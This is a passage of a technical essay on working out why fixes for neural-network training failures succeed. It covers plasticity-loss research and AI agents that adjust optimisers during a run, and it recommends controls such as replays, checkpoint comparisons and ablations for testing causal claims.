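In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) looked for counterexamples to such explanations. They found that networks often lost plasticity without having saturated units. Other proposed causes, including the size of the weights and the rank of the features (roughly, how many independent directions the features use), were also inadequate explanations because their relationship to plasticity changed between settings. Changes in the curvature of the loss were more closely connected to plasticity. Such counterexamples are more informative than another successful repair, since one network that loses plasticity without dormant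 units is enough to show that dormant units aren't always responsible.

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), Lyle and colleagues concluded that several mechanisms contribute independently to plasticity loss. No remedy for a single mechanism prevented the loss in every case, but combinations of remedies were much more robust. Layer normalisation, which normalises the values within each example, worked particularly well with weight decay.

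If this is right, both successful and failed fixes can mislead. Reviving dormant units may restore learning in one network and lead an engineer to treat dormancy as the general cause. In another network, where growing weights alone are enough to prevent learning, the same fix will fail even if dormant units are also a serious problem.

### When a repair seems to be enough

An engineer with a deadline may not care why a repair works, as long as training succeeds. The argument for leaving the explanation until later has become more persuasive now that AI agents can try repairs without supervision.

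*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes OPAL, a system that gives an AI agent control of the optimiser during a single run. The agent monitors training and rewrites the code that updates the weights, and it can use different rules for different groups of weights. The agent carries nothing over from earlier runs. The experiments used Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent.

OPAL is intended for someone who can do only one serious run and has no recipe tuned for the task. To imitate this, Bai and colleagues took a 162-million-parameter language model for which other researchers had already tuned many recipes, then changed the task by training it on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text, or by cutting the batch size to a quarter. OPAL matched or beat the best of five existing recipes in each setting. It also improved two image generators. On one of them, it reduced FID, a measure of how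 much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 2.18 to 1.83.

A smaller experiment on Amharic text gives a better idea of where the gains come from, because it includes a simple alternative:

| Training recipe | Bits per sentence on held-out text (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Official recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the official recipe | 81.11 |
| Official recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
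| OPAL, starting from that recipe | 80.73 |

OPAL gained 2.37 bits over the official recipe, but a learning-rate sweep alone gained 2.59. Once the learning rate was right, OPAL added only another 0.16 bits. The sweep needed several runs and OPAL only one, so OPAL may still have been the better choice for someone with a small budget. But the official recipe's poor learning rate explains nearly all of the improvement, however elaborate the agent's changes were.

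According to Bai and colleagues, the agent also devised strategies for preventing loss spikes and escaping overfitting. An agent's stated reason for a change is a hypothesis. It may well be correct, and it helps a human reviewer see what to test, but the run does not show what would have happened without the change. If an agent edited the optimiser at the start of a narrow loss spike, the loss would recover within a few steps, whatever the agent had changed.

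### Testing an agent's reasons

Lu, Sun and Lin (2026), in *RSI-Opt*, made a comparison of this kind. They studied a similar agent with 20 opportunities to change the optimiser during each run. To see how much the later changes mattered, they took the agent's first modified optimiser and ran it again with no further changes. Their scores give the improvement over the original recipe in standard deviations, averaged over tasks:

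| Agent with a fixed prompt | First three tasks | Three other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First change only | +10.72 | +6.35 |
| All changes | +10.48 | +8.71 |

With this model, the agent changed the program about nine times per run on average. On the first three tasks, which included classifying CIFAR-10 images, changes after the first made no visible difference to the average. On the other three, later changes helped. A log of the agent's reasons would not have shown this difference. But the replay only tests the later changes as a group, so one useful edit could go unnoticed among several useless ones.

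Agents can also make results worse. On the Burgers equation, a standard test problem from fluid dynamics, an agent running on GPT-5.5 ended with an error of 0.141, compared with 0.041 for the original recipe. Lu and colleagues also had a second agent write down lessons for later runs. One was that a drop in loss just after a cut in the learning rate may be temporary and shouldn't count as lasting progress.

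A stronger test of the stated reason for a change is to record a prediction before making it. In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) required this of an agent that could adjust settings such as the learning rate but could not rewrite code. For each change, the agent recorded what it expected to happen and when. A separate program later checked whether the expected mechanism had appeared and whether performance had followed the expected course.

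Rao and Advani deliberately set up a small language model to overfit, and both parts of the agent's prediction came true for 5 of 9 changes. In a simulated robot arm learning to reach a target, both came true for 64 of 86. The agent's expectations were therefore often compatible with what followed. But Rao and Advani caution against reading these figures as prediction accuracy, because the changes overlapped and the program judged several effects against the same stretch of training. A forecast of improvement can also come true because the run was already improving.

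Their robot experiments, in which the researchers introduced the faults themselves, also show how poorly a repair can match the fault. In one version they made nine settings too aggressive, including the learning rates, the amount of exploration and the reward for progress, and they cut the penalty for collisions from 5 to 1. The arm then reached its target safely in only 12% of trials. With the agent in control, this rose to 76%, slightly above the 70% for healthy settings. But the agent left four of the nine faulty settings unchanged, so anyone who inferred the faults from the repair would have missed those four. It also raised the collision penalty to 10, twice its healthy value.

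### When the explanation matters

Engineers can do a great deal without explanations when each trial takes little time and computing power. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that searched for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Over two weeks they made about 10,000 runs, and the best recipe reduced the number of steps from 2,990 to 2,930. Each run took about 1.4 hours on one graphics processor, so the agents could test whatever they thought of. Nobody can test 10,000 repairs on a 375-billion-parameter model, so its engineers have to predict from small runs which repair will work. To do that, they need some account of why the repair worked in the small runs.

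Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds a limit that rises as the learning rate falls. Suppose a small model has a curvature of 21 and diverges at a learning rate of 0.1, where the limit is 20. Lowering the rate to 0.09 raises the limit to about 22, and lowering it to 0.05 raises it to 40. Either change fixes the small model, and 0.09 is the less drastic one, but only 0.05 will work for a larger model with a curvature of 30. An engineer who knows that curvature was the problem can measure it in the larger model and choose the rate accordingly. Knowing only that both changes worked gives no reason to prefer 0.05. In practice, the curvature also changes with the learning rate, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

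Repairs can fail to transfer even between models of similar size. Lu and colleagues applied an optimiser from the library their agents had built, unchanged, to several tasks. It did nearly as well as the full agent on an image generator, but reduced a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56% to 35%. The code came with instructions to check the role of each group of weights and the learning rates first. Qiu and Yao's correction for flash attention also failed in a larger model, and knowing the mechanism helped to explain why.

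Explanations also help teams choose between repairs that work equally well today. Humbatova and colleagues found dozens of equivalent repairs for some faulty networks. Suppose either batch normalisation or a lower learning rate would fix a run, and the team later has to cut its minibatch to a single example to save memory. In a fully connected layer, each value is then its own mean, so batch normalisation turns every value into zero before applying the learned shift. The team could still use the lower learning rate, though it might have to reduce it further because the gradients would be noisier.

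### Controls that strengthen a causal claim

The simplest control is to repeat the failed run without the repair, using several seeds, to see how often it succeeds anyway. If the repair was made partway through a run, the engineer can resume twice from a checkpoint saved just before it, once with the repair and once without, using the same batches. This comparison would have shown whether OPAL's response to a loss spike had any effect.

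It also helps to compare the repair with a different intervention that uses about as much compute. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that adds small programs to a network as new layers when it finds something the network is failing to learn. In a transformer trained on classical algorithms, these layers raised accuracy from 33% to 79% on problem sizes between those in the training data. Without the layers, training for twice as long did not solve the problem, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. In a separate experiment, doubleAI added the same layers at the start of training and found that the timing mattered, so a repair that works at one point in a run may not work at another.

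When a fix that changes X works, changing X by a second method tests whether the benefit came from X or from something else the first fix did. For example, if large output logits caused the failure, both z-loss and mu-centring should help, since both control the logits, though in different ways. If both do help, that is stronger evidence than two successes with z-loss. The evidence is weaker if the two methods share a side effect, as different kinds of normalisation may.

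The most demanding control keeps the repair but restores the abnormal X, as Santurkar and colleagues did by adding noise after batch normalisation. If training still succeeds, the repair didn't need to correct X. If training fails again, X is probably involved, but the engineer should check that restoring it hasn't created a new problem. For example, a failure caused by noise large enough to ruin any network would not have been evidence about batch normalisation.

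Lipton and Steinhardt note that ablation, which removes parts of a method one at a time, is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the method. Removing a repair and seeing the failure return only confirms that the repair was needed. Creating the suspected fault in a healthy run and comparing the resulting failure with the original is more convincing. A large enough learning rate will make almost any run diverge, but if the original loss declined smoothly for thousands of steps before it exploded, a test run that diverges at step ten has probably failed for another reason.
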